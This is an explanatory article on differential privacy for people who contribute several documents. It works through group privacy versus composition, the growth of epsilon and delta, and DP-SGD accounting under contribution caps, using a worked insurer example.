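# Differential privacy when one person contributes several documents: the linear growth of epsilon and its alternatives

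## What differential privacy protects when a person wrote several documents

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a published result can reveal about any one item in the data behind it. The result may be a statistic, a table of artificial records or a trained language model. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced the idea in 2006. The US Census Bureau and several large technology companies have since used it to publish population figures, usually adding random noise to hide individuals.

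The phrase "any one item" can mean a single document or everything that one person wrote. The two readings are equivalent for someone who wrote one document but can differ enormously for a prolific writer, and collections of text tend to contain a few very prolific writers. The Enron emails, the correspondence of a collapsed energy company, are often used to test private training. In *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024) counted a median of 2 training records per sender in the Enron emails, an average of 13.2 and a maximum of 5,049.

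### A count with noise

Suppose a health insurer keeps the messages customers send to its support desk. Ana has sent ten, all of which mention her diabetes. Ben has sent one, which also mentions diabetes. The insurer wants to publish how many messages mention diabetes, and the true number is 40.

The exact figure is risky even though it names nobody. Someone who already knew the content of every message except Ben's could count 39, subtract that from the exact figure, and learn what Ben wrote about. Differential privacy deliberately guards against even this unlikely observer. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a guide to producing private synthetic data, describes an attacker who may have all the other data in the dataset, large computing resources and outside sources to link it with. A guarantee against that attacker does not depend on guesses about what outsiders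 know.

The insurer therefore adds noise to the count before publishing it. To state what the noise achieves, the definition compares two neighbouring datasets, D and D′, which are identical except for one item, such as Ben's message. Write M for the randomised method and S for any set of possible outputs. The method is differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets and every S,

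Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The inequality must also hold with D and D′ swapped. Epsilon (ε) limits how much one item can change the probability of any output. An epsilon of 0.1 allows a change by a factor of about 1.1, an epsilon of 1 about 2.7, and an epsilon of 10 about 22,000, so a smaller epsilon means more privacy. Ponomareva and colleagues treat values under one as strong protection and values below ten as reasonable. NIST (2023), the US standards institute, was more cautious in a draft of its guidelines on differential privacy. It regarded values up to one as conservative and warned that large values may give no meaningful protection.

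Delta (δ) is a small allowance by which the epsilon bound may be exceeded. It has to be very small because, as an example from NIST shows, a method that picks one person out of n and publishes that person's data without noise still meets the definition when delta is larger than 1/n. Practitioners therefore set delta well below one over the number of items in the dataset.

The amount of noise the insurer needs depends on the count's sensitivity, which is the most that one item can change it. Adding or removing one message changes the count by at most 1, so the sensitivity is 1. A standard method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric with a sharp peak at zero, and sets its scale to the sensitivity divided by epsilon (Ding, Chen and Dong, 2026, *Hybrid-PDP*, preliminaries). This satisfies the inequality with delta equal to zero. With an epsilon of 1, the scale is 1,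 and the published figure is usually within 2 of the true count of 40.

This works reasonably well for Ben. An observer who knows all the other messages now has to decide whether the true count is 39 or 40. The best rule is to guess 40 when the published figure exceeds 39.5 and 39 otherwise. This rule is wrong about 30 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss.

### The privacy unit

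For Ana, an observer who knows every message except hers has to decide whether the true figure is 30 or 40, and noise of scale 1 is rarely large enough to hide a difference of ten. Guessing 40 whenever the published figure exceeds 35, and 30 otherwise, is wrong about three times in a thousand. The single epsilon the insurer stated for its release therefore describes Ben's protection but overstates Ana's protection as a person.

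The mathematics is correct, but the insurer chose the message as its privacy unit, meaning what differs between neighbouring datasets, so removing all ten of Ana's messages does not produce a neighbouring dataset. Differential privacy with a single record as the unit is called record-level privacy (also example-level, event-level or item-level privacy). If the unit is everything attributed to one person or account, the guarantee is called user-level privacy, and removing all ten of Ana's messages does produce a neighbouring dataset. User-level privacy is stronger at the same epsilon, because a guarantee that covers removing all of Ana's messages also covers removing any one of them, but not the reverse.

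In a more extreme example from NIST's draft, one customer buys 610 of the 632 lattes a coffee stand sells in a month. Record-level privacy hides whether the customer bought one latte more or less, but it isn't guaranteed to hide whether they bought fewer than 30 or more than 200.

Record-level privacy still gives Ana some protection. If she mentions a broken wrist in one message and nowhere else, the stated epsilon covers that message exactly as it covers Ben's. But it does not cover whatever her messages have in common. Her diabetes, which she mentions ten times, is the clearest example, but the same applies to her account number, her habits of phrasing or the fact that she is a customer. Ponomareva and colleagues make this point about a banking assistant, where record-level privacy may not stop a model from memorising an account number that recurs across one user's conversations.

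The unit can also lie between these two, or be smaller than a record. Desfontaines's thesis *Lowering the cost of anonymization* describes a proposal to hide whether a user ever visited a given website, but not whether they went there once or many times. A similar unit for Ana would protect whether she ever mentioned diabetes. In text, a record can be a whole document or a single paragraph, so an insurer that split its messages into paragraphs could report the same epsilon while protecting less.

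The term "user" also needs care, because organisations can usually identify the account behind a record but rarely the person. Ponomareva and colleagues note that if a system has an epsilon of 1 per account, someone with two accounts might have an effective epsilon of 2. User-level privacy also protects a private fact less well when several users mention it, as when relatives write about the same family member's illness, than when only one user does.

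The meaning of a stated epsilon also depends on how neighbouring datasets are defined. With add-or-remove neighbours, one dataset contains a unit that the other lacks. Replace-one neighbours have the same number of units but differ in the contents of one, so a method may publish the size of the dataset without noise. Ponomareva and colleagues count a replace-one guarantee as roughly twice as strong as an add-or-remove guarantee with the same epsilon, which makes direct comparisons of epsilon between papers unreliable.

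### Ten records in one run, or ten runs on one record

Suppose the insurer publishes its noisy count once. All ten of Ana's messages affect that count, so her privacy depends on how well one draw of noise hides ten records together, which is the subject of group privacy.

Now suppose the insurer publishes ten noisy counts from the same messages, with new noise each time. Ben's single message affects all ten counts, and an observer can combine them, for instance by averaging away some of the noise. Composition describes how much the ten releases reveal together. Group privacy is irrelevant to Ben because he has only one record, but composition still applies to him.

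Ding and colleagues state group privacy and composition as separate lemmas. The two are easy to mix up because the simplest bound for each is a sum, with epsilon added once per record for group privacy and once per run for composition. Chua and colleagues, for example, present the step from record level to user level as a consequence of composition, but give the formula for group privacy. A finer analysis separates the two. Because each run draws fresh noise, the total privacy loss over many runs can grow more slowly than the number of runs. Ten records in a single run share one draw of noise, so a favourable result about repeated runs cannot simply be carried over to people with many records.

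Both effects can affect the same person. *From One Query to Many* (Zhang, 2026) surveys systems in which a language model looks up private documents to answer questions. A patient with several documents in such a collection has weaker protection in each answer than a patient with one, and every further answer can add to the patient's total privacy loss.

### One step of private training

Training a language model combines the two effects in much the same way. The usual private method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi et al., 2016) set out. Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights in many small steps, each guided by gradients. A record's gradient is a vector that gives how fast, and in which direction, the model's error on that record changes as each weight increases.

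Each step of DP-SGD starts with a random batch of records. The program computes a separate gradient for each record and clips any gradient longer than a set threshold C by scaling it down to length C. It then sums the gradients and adds Gaussian noise whose standard deviation is C times a chosen noise multiplier. Finally, it divides by the batch size and moves the weights a short distance in the direction opposite the result.

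Clipping gives the sum a known sensitivity. Without it, one unusual record could produce a gradient of any length, and no fixed amount of noise would be sure to hide it. Programmers often clip gradients in non-private training too, but there they can usually clip just the average, which does not bound the influence of any single record.

With records as the unit, Ben's message can shift the sum by at most C. Ana's ten messages can shift it by up to ten times C if they all land in the same batch and pull in the same direction. Messages that repeat a fact could plausibly pull in the same direction, but a batch containing all ten is rare. If the program includes each message with a probability of 1 in 100, Ben's message appears in 1 per cent of the steps. At least one of Ana's appears in nearly 10 per cent, but two or more appear together in only about 0.4 per cent. Most of her extra exposure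 in this example therefore comes from appearing in more steps rather than from appearing several times in one. The privacy loss then accumulates over all the steps of training, and composition is used to account for the total.

### Two ways to cover the whole person

The insurer can keep the message as its unit and account for the number of messages per person. To do so, it sets a contribution cap, k, on the number of records any one person may have in the data and discards the excess. It then works out what the record-level guarantee implies when k records change together. The simplest way is the linear rule, which holds for any method and multiplies epsilon by k, so Ana's epsilon becomes 10. Delta also worsens, often faster. The resulting epsilon can be too large to have practical meaning. In Zhang's example, a patient has twenty records under a record-level epsilon of 10, and the rule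 guarantees that patient only an epsilon of 200.

Alternatively, the insurer can hold Ana's epsilon at 1 and accept less accurate results. *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2026) reports that counts and similar queries then need k times the noise, which in the example means an average error of 10 on a true count of 40.

The other approach is to merge each person's data into one unit, which can mean combining the texts themselves or quantities computed from them. For the count, the insurer would include each customer at most once. Ana and Ben then each change the figure by 1, so the sensitivity is 1 again and both get an epsilon of 1 with the original amount of noise. However, the published figure now counts customers instead of messages. If everybody except Ana wrote once, the true value falls from 40 to 31.

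Chua and colleagues test a counterpart for training, in which they average the gradients from a person's records and clip the average, so that Ana's messages together can shift the sum by no more than C. Pasting Ana's ten messages into one file would not protect her any better if the insurer still let that file add ten to the count. In the document-lookup systems that Zhang surveys, merging also changes the text the model uses to answer, because the system scores and retrieves a patient's merged file as a single document.

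## General proofs: why k records can cost k times epsilon

The proof of the linear rule applies the record-level definition k times in a row. Many methods have a privacy loss below k times epsilon, but a count with Laplace noise reaches it, so no theorem that covers every method can replace k with a smaller factor.

### A chain of datasets

Let D₀ be the insurer's full dataset, including Ana's ten messages. Remove her messages one at a time to get D₁, D₂ and so on, down to D₁₀, which contains none of them. Each of these eleven datasets differs from the next by one message, so the record-level inequality holds for each consecutive pair. With delta equal to zero, any set of outputs S satisfies

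Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^(2ε) · Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S] ≤ … ≤ e^(10ε) · Pr[M(D₁₀) ∈ S]

The same steps in reverse order give the inequality with D₀ and D₁₀ swapped, so Ana's epsilon is at most 10ε. The argument works for any k. A person with fewer than k records needs a shorter chain, so under a contribution cap of k, everyone's epsilon is at most kε. Without a cap, the bound that covers everyone depends on the largest number of records from one person. For the Enron sender with 5,049 training records, a record-level epsilon of 1 gives a person-level bound of 5,049.

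The insurer never runs its method on the datasets in the middle of the chain. The proof can still use them because differential privacy covers every pair of neighbouring datasets, including hypothetical ones. If the insurer had checked the inequality only for neighbouring pairs that include its real dataset, the proof would stop after one step.

The proof applies equally whether the ten messages come from one person or ten strangers, which is why the result is called group privacy. Mironov (2017), in *Renyi Differential Privacy*, gives the example of a family, whose protection weakens in proportion to the number of relatives in the data. The linear rule therefore gives Ana the same epsilon whether her messages all repeat one fact or have nothing in common.

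*Private Counting of Distinct and k-Occurring Items in Time Windows* (2022) notes that the chain also works for any definition of neighbours. With replace-one neighbours, each step swaps one of Ana's messages for other text, so the last dataset contains ten substitutes in place of her messages.

Preparing the data can increase the number of records one person contributes, which raises that person's epsilon. Mironov analyzes group privacy using transformations that turn a change in one input record into at most c changes in the output. If the insurer splits each message into at most five paragraphs and then applies a method with an epsilon of 1 per paragraph, the guaranteed epsilon is 5 per message and 50 for Ana's ten messages.

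### How delta grows

With a delta above zero, each step of the chain adds an allowance, and later steps multiply it. Write Pᵢ for Pr[M(Dᵢ) ∈ S]. The first two steps are P₀ ≤ e^ε · P₁ + δ and P₁ ≤ e^ε · P₂ + δ. Substituting the second into the first gives

P₀ ≤ e^(2ε) · P₂ + (1 + e^ε) · δ

A third step adds e^(2ε) · δ, a fourth adds e^(3ε) · δ, and so on. After k steps, the person's epsilon is kε and the person's delta is

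δ · (1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)) = δ · (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

*Tight Bounds for Differentially Private Anonymized Histograms* (2021) gives the result in this form. Vadhan's widely used tutorial, *The Complexity of Differential Privacy* (2017), gives a simpler and looser bound, k · e^(kε) · δ, which holds because none of the k terms in the sum exceeds e^(kε) · δ. Vadhan's later *Errata to the Complexity of Differential Privacy* (2017) notes that 1/(e^ε − 1) can replace the factor k, which brings the bound very close to the full sum.

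Delta grows only mildly when epsilon is small. If ε is 0.1 and δ is one in a million, a person with ten records has an epsilon of 1 and a delta of about 1.6 × 10⁻⁵. If ε is 1 and δ is unchanged, the same person has an epsilon of 10 and a delta of about 0.013, nearly 13,000 times the original. Vadhan's simpler formula gives a delta of 0.22 for this second case. With fifteen records and ε still at 1, the first formula gives a delta above 1, which guarantees nothing.

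Chua and colleagues print the numerator as e^(kε−1), which appears to be a misplaced exponent. For a person with one record, delta should not change, but at an epsilon of 1 the printed version reduces it to 58 per cent of its value. For ten records, it gives 0.0047 instead of 0.013. The error should not affect their results, because they used a tighter calculation in their experiments.

A common way to protect a person with k records is to run the method at ε/k and δ/k. This gives the intended epsilon but not the intended delta. For a target epsilon of 8 with ten records each, the method runs at 0.8, and the sum in the formula is about 2,430. Dividing delta by ten therefore leaves a general bound on delta of 243 times the target. The insurer would have to divide delta by 2,430 instead, so for a target of 10⁻⁶ the method would run at about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. At a target epsilon of 1, the bound is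 only 1.6 times the target delta, which may be why the error is easy to overlook.

Ganesh (2024) warns in *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling via Mixture of Gaussians* that such small starting values can make accounting software numerically unstable.

Some real methods come close to the growth in the formula. Suppose the insurer wants to publish words and codes that appear in many messages, and each message contributes one of them. For each item that appears in any message, the program counts the messages containing it, adds Laplace noise of scale 1, and publishes the item if the result exceeds about 14.1. An item found in a single message has a one in a million chance of being published, so the method has a record-level epsilon of 1 and a delta of 10⁻⁶. If Ana's account number appears in ten of her messages and nowhere else, the probability that it is published is 0.8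 per cent, and the general bound is 1.3 per cent. With fifteen messages the probability is 79 per cent, and anyone who sees the number in the published list can be certain that she is in the data.

Bun and Steinke (2016) write in *Concentrated Differential Privacy* that the general guarantee becomes meaningless at a group size of roughly ln(1/δ)/ε, which is about 14 in this example. They add that some accurate methods for publishing histograms depend on this breakdown. If an insurer uses one of these methods, a better proof cannot provide a meaningful guarantee for customers with many records. The insurer has to limit how many records each customer contributes or change the method.

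### Why no general theorem can beat the linear rule

In the earlier count, 40 messages mention diabetes, ten of them Ana's, and the added Laplace noise has scale 1/ε. The probability density of the published figure at a value y is proportional to e^(−ε|y−40|) with her messages and to e^(−ε|y−30|) without them. For every y of 40 or more, the first density is exactly e^(10ε) times the second. At an epsilon of 1, the figure is at least 40 half the time if her messages are in the data, and about 2 times in 100,000 if they are not. The ratio is about 22,000, the maximum that an epsilon of 10 permits.

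A general theorem that gave Ana an epsilon of 9.9 would be false for this count. *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data* includes the standard result that Laplace noise produces the largest possible ratio with probability one half.

The factor of k is exact for epsilon, but it slightly overstates how well an observer can do. An epsilon of 10 alone would allow an observer to detect Ana's ten messages with an error rate of about 5 in 100,000. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (2026) proves that no method with an epsilon of 1 per record allows an error rate that low. When k is even, the largest possible gap between an observer's rates of correct and false detection is 1 − e^(−kε/2), and Laplace noise reaches it. For Ana's messages, the average error rate is therefore at least 3.4 in 1,000, about 70 times the rate that an epsilon of 10 alone would allow.

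Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, had found the same pattern with a different method. They described privacy by a curve that gives the lowest possible rate of missed detections for each rate of false alarms. If k grows while kε stays fixed, the curve for k records approaches the curve for telling two Laplace distributions apart. At k = 4 and kε = 1, the two curves already agree to within 0.005. An epsilon of 10 that comes from ten records at 1 each is therefore a somewhat better guarantee than an epsilon of 10 applied directly to the whole person. The difference matters little for Ana, because an observer who is wrong three times in a thousand has effectively identified her messages.

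No method can both hide a person who supplies most of the data and report the total accurately, however it accounts for privacy. Vadhan points out that differential privacy stops being useful when epsilon is below one over the number of records, because changing the records one at a time can turn any dataset into any other, so the outputs must be nearly the same for all of them. The customer who bought 610 of a coffee stand's 632 lattes is an extreme case of the same problem. If a method gives that customer a user-level epsilon of 1 with delta equal to zero, no output can be more than 2.7 times as likely with the purchases as without them, although the true totals are 632 and 22. The method therefore cannot come within 300 of the truth more than 73 per cent of the time on both datasets.

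### Many runs instead of many records

Composition covers the other case, in which several private analyses use the same people's data. In *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, Steinke (2022) calls composition the most important property of differential privacy.

Basic composition resembles the linear rule, but k is the number of analyses instead of the number of records. Suppose the insurer publishes k counts with fresh noise each time, and Ben's one message affects them all. Because the noise is independent, the probability of any list of k results is the product of k separate probabilities. Removing Ben's message changes each probability by a factor of at most e^ε, so it changes the product by a factor of at most e^(kε). Delta grows only to kδ. Roughly, each run has a chance of about δ of exceeding its epsilon bound, so the chance that at least one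 of k runs exceeds it is at most about kδ. Running each analysis at ε/k and δ/k is therefore correct for k runs, and the faulty recipe for k records may come from confusing the two cases.

A better bound exists when the individual epsilons are small. The privacy loss of an output is the logarithm of the ratio between its probabilities under the two datasets. If the insurer publishes 100 counts at an epsilon of 0.1, Ben's loss in each count lies between −0.1 and 0.1 and averages at most 0.005. The total over all 100 counts averages at most 0.5, with a standard deviation of at most about 1. The total reaches 10 only if every count has the largest possible loss, which under Laplace noise has a probability of one in 2¹⁰⁰.

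In 2010, Cynthia Dwork, Guy Rothblum and Salil Vadhan turned this reasoning into the advanced composition theorem. For any extra allowance δ′ above zero, k runs together have a delta of kδ + δ′ and an epsilon of

ε · √(2k · ln(1/δ′)) + kε · (e^ε − 1)

The first term grows with the square root of k, and it dominates when ε is small. With 100 runs at ε = 0.1 and δ′ = 10⁻⁶, the total ε is about 6.3 instead of 10.

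The improvement disappears when the runs are few or the epsilons large. For ten runs at an epsilon of 1, the formula gives about 34, compared with 10 from simple addition. Sharper results by Bun and Steinke reduce the 34 to about 22, which is still worse than addition. All three bounds are valid, so an analyst uses the smallest. At an epsilon of 0.1 and the same δ′, the 2010 formula gives a smaller bound than addition only from 35 runs upward, and it never does so at an epsilon above about 0.69.

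Applying the square root to records instead of runs would seriously understate the privacy loss. Suppose Ana had written 100 messages about diabetes and the insurer published a single count at an epsilon of 0.1. All 100 messages share one draw of noise, and her privacy loss is exactly 10 with probability one half. Someone who used advanced composition here would report an epsilon of 6.3 with a delta of one in a million, but the correct delta at that epsilon is about 0.84.

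### The same contrast with Gaussian noise

DP-SGD and many other methods use Gaussian noise, whose privacy guarantee is awkward to summarize with a single pair of epsilon and delta. Two other measures describe this guarantee exactly and distinguish group privacy from composition more clearly.

The first is Gaussian differential privacy, introduced by Dong and colleagues. A method satisfies it with parameter μ if detecting a change of one record is at least as hard as telling, from one draw, whether a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 is centred at 0 or at μ. Adding Gaussian noise to a quantity gives a μ equal to the quantity's sensitivity divided by the noise's standard deviation. Dong and colleagues consider a μ of 0.5 reasonably private, 1 borderline and 3 basically not private.

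Suppose the insurer adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2 to its count. Ben's message shifts the count by 1, so his μ is 0.5, and an observer trying to detect the message is wrong 40 per cent of the time. Ana's ten messages shift the count by 10, so her μ is 5, and the observer is wrong 0.6 per cent of the time. Dong and colleagues prove that, in general, k records multiply μ by k and that this cannot be improved.

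Composition multiplies μ by the square root of k. If the insurer publishes ten such counts with fresh noise, Ben's μ rises to 1.58, and the observer's error rate falls to 21 per cent. Averaging the ten counts, whose noise is drawn independently, reduces the standard deviation of the noise only by a factor of the square root of ten.

The second measure is zero-concentrated differential privacy, or zCDP, which Bun and Steinke introduced as a variant of an earlier definition by Dwork and Rothblum. It uses the Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The divergence has an order α, and a higher order gives more weight to outputs that are much likelier under one dataset than the other. A method satisfies zCDP with parameter ρ if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets and every α above 1,

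D_α(M(D) ‖ M(D′)) ≤ ρ · α

This makes the privacy loss behave roughly like a normal variable with mean ρ and variance 2ρ. For Gaussian noise, ρ is μ²/2. Composition adds the values of ρ, so k runs give kρ, while a group of k records gives k²ρ. The linear rule reflects the same k-fold increase in the shift; k is squared here only because ρ depends on the square of the shift.

Bun and Steinke also prove the k² bound with a chain of datasets, but Rényi divergences do not add along a chain. Their inequality for combining two links requires a higher order on each. To bound the whole chain at order α, the last link must be bounded at order kα, which adds kρα to the bound. The other k − 1 links together add k(k − 1)ρα. The total is k²ρα, which Gaussian noise attains exactly.

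The following table collects the growth rates.

| Measure | k records in one run | k runs on one record |
|---|---|---|
| ε, with δ = 0 | kε | kε |
| δ, with epsilon at kε | δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1) | kδ |
| μ, Gaussian differential privacy | kμ | √k · μ |
| ρ, zCDP | k²ρ | kρ |

These measures can give a usable answer where the general formula gives none. Ben's μ of 0.5 corresponds to a ρ of 0.125, which Bun and Steinke's conversion turns into an epsilon of about 2.8 at a delta of 10⁻⁶. After ten runs, his epsilon is about 9.6. Ana's ten records in one run give her a ρ of 12.5 and an epsilon of about 39 at the same delta. Her epsilon is 14 times Ben's for one run, more than the linear rule's factor of 10. The general formula would give her a smaller epsilon, 28, but with a delta far above 1, which guarantees nothing.

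Rényi differential privacy, defined by Mironov, bounds the divergence at one chosen order or several. Composition is again simple because bounds at the same order add up, as *Cohere* (2023), a paper on managing privacy across large systems, explains. Groups are harder because each link of the chain needs a higher order. By Bun and Steinke's inequality, a record-level bound at order 2α gives a bound for two records only at order α, and that bound can be up to three times as large. An analyst who wants to cover people with many records therefore has to track high orders from the start.

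### Documents privatised one by one, and documents used together

For a person with several documents, the choice between group privacy and composition depends on where the noise enters.

Suppose a program rewrites each of Ana's ten messages separately, with fresh noise for each, and the insurer releases the rewritten versions. Composition then bounds her total privacy loss. Her epsilon and delta are each at most ten times the figure for one message, and with Gaussian noise her μ grows only by the square root of ten. This holds even if all ten messages mention her diabetes, because only the noise has to be independent, not the texts. The advanced composition theorem still helps only if the epsilon per message is small, and it may not be for privatised text.

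If the insurer later trains a model on the rewritten messages alone, the training adds no privacy loss, because noise was added to each message separately before training combined them. This follows from a standard property called post-processing, which Dong and colleagues prove: no computation on a private output can make the original data easier to detect.

Joint training on the original messages with DP-SGD involves group privacy within each batch and composition across steps, so neither k nor the square root of k is the right factor for the whole run. The general lemma remains valid, but Ganesh considers it unlikely to be tight for DP-SGD because it depends only on a single pair of epsilon and delta, not on how DP-SGD works. Ganesh obtains tighter results by analysing the group and the random sampling together, as do Schuchardt, Stoian and colleagues (2024) in *Group Privacy Amplification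 and Unified Amplification by Subsampling for Rényi Differential Privacy*.

### Why splitting the data does not help

A third rule, parallel composition, seems to solve Ana's problem. If an analyst divides a dataset into separate parts and runs a private method once on each, the epsilon for the whole release is only the largest epsilon used on any part. This is because each record belongs to one part, so adding or removing it affects only that part's result.

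Suppose the insurer sorts its messages by month and publishes a diabetes count for each month, with Laplace noise and an epsilon of 1. Ben's single message affects one count, so his epsilon for the entire series is 1. Ana wrote one message in each of ten months, so removing all of them changes ten counts. Each count can add a privacy loss of up to 1, for a total of up to 10. If she had sent all ten messages in the same month, removing them would change a single count by ten, and her epsilon would still be 10.

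*Tight End-to-End Accounting* proves a general bound for methods that include the exponential mechanism, which chooses an option at random and favours those with higher scores. For a person with k records, the bound on the range of the privacy loss is k times the bound for one record, however the records are distributed across the parts. The proof follows a chain within each part and then adds the results.

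With Gaussian noise, how the records are spread across months does matter. At a standard deviation of 2 per monthly count, ten messages in ten different months give Ana a μ of 1.58, and ten messages in one month give her a μ of 5. The insurer can promise the lower figure only if it enforces a limit of one message per customer per month, as well as the overall cap of ten. Otherwise the guarantee has to cover a customer who sends all ten messages in one month.

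Parallel composition works for whole people if the insurer divides the data by customer instead of by month. All of Ana's messages then fall into one part, and removing them leaves the other parts unchanged. Her privacy loss therefore does not add up across parts, but the division does not reduce the loss within her own part, where the method must still protect all ten messages together.

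## Calculations for particular methods: how fast epsilon really grows

The general lemma covers every method, so its epsilon has to be large enough for the worst one. An analyst who knows that the insurer trains with DP-SGD can calculate directly how much Ana's ten messages change the output. The resulting epsilon is lower than the lemma's, sometimes much lower, but still somewhat more than ten times Ben's at the same delta.

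### What a single epsilon leaves out

For a private method, each epsilon has a smallest delta for which the privacy guarantee holds, and these pairs form a curve. For example, one training run has 2,000 steps and a noise multiplier of 2, and each step's batch includes each record with probability 1 in 100. The curve for one record passes through an epsilon of 1.04 at a delta of 10⁻⁶ and an epsilon of 1.94 at a delta of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶.

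The general lemma uses only one point on this curve. For ten records and a final delta of 10⁻⁶, the best starting point has an epsilon of 1.94 and a delta of 4 × 10⁻¹⁶. Vadhan's version of the lemma turns this into an epsilon of about 19, while a direct calculation gives about 14. The lemma gives a higher epsilon because it must also hold for any method that matches DP-SGD at that point but is much worse elsewhere. The lemma is also hard to apply in software because the starting delta is close to the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic.

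Using the whole curve helps, but it may not be enough. *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data* notes that different points on a curve can come from different pairs of datasets, so a conversion that combines them can describe a privacy loss that no single pair produces. To avoid this, the analyst has to work with the probabilities of the method's actual outputs.

### From one step to the whole run

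Ganesh does this calculation for DP-SGD, assuming an observer who knows everyone's messages except Ana's and sees the model after every step. In any one step, the other people's messages in the batch have the same distribution whether or not Ana is in the data, so Ganesh can treat them as known and subtract their gradients. This leaves Gaussian noise plus, if Ana is in the data, the clipped gradients of any of her messages that entered the batch.

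The number of her messages in the batch, J, is random. If she has k messages and each enters independently with probability q, J follows a binomial distribution:

Pr[J = j] = (k choose j) · q^j · (1 − q)^(k−j)

These messages shift the sum most, by J times C, when their clipped gradients all have length C and point the same way. Ganesh proves this is the worst case. The observer therefore needs only a single number, x, measured in units of C. It comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the noise multiplier, centred at 0 without Ana and at J with her.

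Her privacy loss at an observed value x is then

L(x) = ln Σⱼ Pr[J = j] · e^((2jx − j²)/(2σ²))

Suppose σ is 2 and the observed value is 6, three standard deviations above zero. Ana's loss in that step is 0.28, and Ben's, with k = 1, is 0.029.

Sampling and noise are independent at each step, so the total loss over the run is a sum of independent one-step losses. The program computes the distribution of this total by convolving the one-step distribution with itself T times. The delta for any chosen epsilon is the average of 1 − e^(ε−L) over all outcomes whose total loss L exceeds epsilon. The program repeats the calculation with the two datasets swapped and keeps the larger delta.

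This analysis cannot be improved for this observer, apart from small numerical errors. Ganesh constructs a training problem in which the privacy loss exactly equals the calculated loss. Every record except Ana's has a gradient of zero, and the gradients of her records all have the maximum length and the same direction. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy* (Charles, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024) states this as an optimality theorem for record-level sampling with a contribution cap. For every epsilon, the calculation gives a valid delta, and for any smaller delta there is a setting in which the guarantee fails. Loose accounting therefore cannot explain any case in which record-level sampling performs worse than a method that merges each person's data.

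### Nearly linear growth

Ganesh tested the calculation on a common benchmark setting, 20 passes through 50,000 training images in 2,000 steps, with q = 0.01 and a delta of 10⁻⁶. Epsilon stayed close to k times its one-record value, even at an epsilon of about 50. Over the same range, the general lemma's epsilon grew exponentially. With a noise multiplier of 1, the implementation of the lemma in TensorFlow Privacy, a widely used library, returned an infinite epsilon for nine or more records, while the direct calculation still gave close to k times the one-record value. Charles and colleagues found the same contrast with the same number of steps, sampling rate and delta.

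The straight line in Ganesh's comparison is a lower limit, however. With a noise multiplier of 2, ten times the one-record epsilon is 10.4, but the correct epsilon for ten records is about 14. If the insurer multiplied epsilon by ten and left delta at 10⁻⁶, it would overstate Ana's protection, because her delta at an epsilon of 10.4 is several hundred times larger than 10⁻⁶.

A rough formula shows where the near-linear growth comes from. When the noise is large compared with the shift in a single step, the whole run resembles one Gaussian release with

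μ ≈ k · q · √T / σ

Here μ is the parameter of Gaussian differential privacy. It grows in proportion to the number of records and to the square root of the number of steps, which matches the earlier rules for group privacy and composition. Epsilon grows slightly faster than μ, as it does for a single count with Gaussian noise.

Charles and colleagues also compare this growth with the noise needed when sampling whole people and clipping one averaged gradient per person. They conjecture that, at the same sampling probability, record-level sampling never needs more than k times the noise multiplier that person-level sampling needs. They prove a weaker version, for Rényi divergence at whole-number orders and in one direction only. The reason is that a person's records enter the batch independently, so a typical batch contains few of them, whereas a sampled person contributes everything at once.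 A person's total contribution over many steps is the same on average, but occasional large shifts weaken privacy more than frequent small ones.

### Why a higher cap can cost almost nothing

Charles and colleagues also report that raising the contribution cap from 1 to 16 had almost no effect on the noise required for record-level sampling, which seems to contradict linear growth. They calculated this for 1,024 people with 32 records each, over 1,000 steps with an average batch of 64.

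The difference comes from the sampling rate, q, which Ganesh's test keeps at 0.01 as k rises. Charles and colleagues hold the batch size fixed, so a higher cap adds records to the dataset and lowers the rate, from 1 in 16 (64/1,024) at a cap of 1 to 1 in 256 at a cap of 16. At both caps a batch contains an average of one sixteenth of a record from each person, and the rough formula depends on k and q only through their product. Epsilon still rises slightly because a batch can now contain several of a person's records, but at a cap of 16 this happens in only 0.18 per cent of steps.

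The next table applies the calculation to an insurer with 10,000 customers, a noise multiplier of 2 and a delta of 10⁻⁶. The last column gives epsilon for a customer with as many records as the cap allows.

| Data and training | Records | Average batch | q | Steps | k · q | Epsilon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One record per customer | 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 2,000 | 0.01 | 1.0 |
| Ten per customer, same rate | 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 2,000 | 0.1 | 14 |
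| Ten per customer, same batch size | 100,000 | 100 | 0.001 | 2,000 | 0.01 | 1.0 |
| Ten per customer, same batch size and number of passes | 100,000 | 100 | 0.001 | 20,000 | 0.01 | 3.6 |
| Cap of ten, but only 100 customers have more than one record | 10,900 | 100 | 0.0092 | 2,000 | 0.092 | 13 |

The insurer's run with an epsilon of 14 uses batches ten times larger, so the noise in each step is ten times smaller after the program divides by the batch size. With the batch size fixed, epsilon stays at 1.0, but the run makes only two passes through the data instead of 20. Restoring the 20 passes takes ten times as many steps, which raises epsilon to 3.6.

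The last row shows a case where a higher cap adds little data but requires much more noise. If 9,900 customers wrote once and 100 wrote at least ten times, raising the cap from one to ten adds only 900 records, an increase of 9 per cent. The sampling rate barely falls, so k times q rises more than ninefold. To bring epsilon back to 1, the insurer would have to raise the noise multiplier from 2 to about 17, and the extra noise would affect the whole model.

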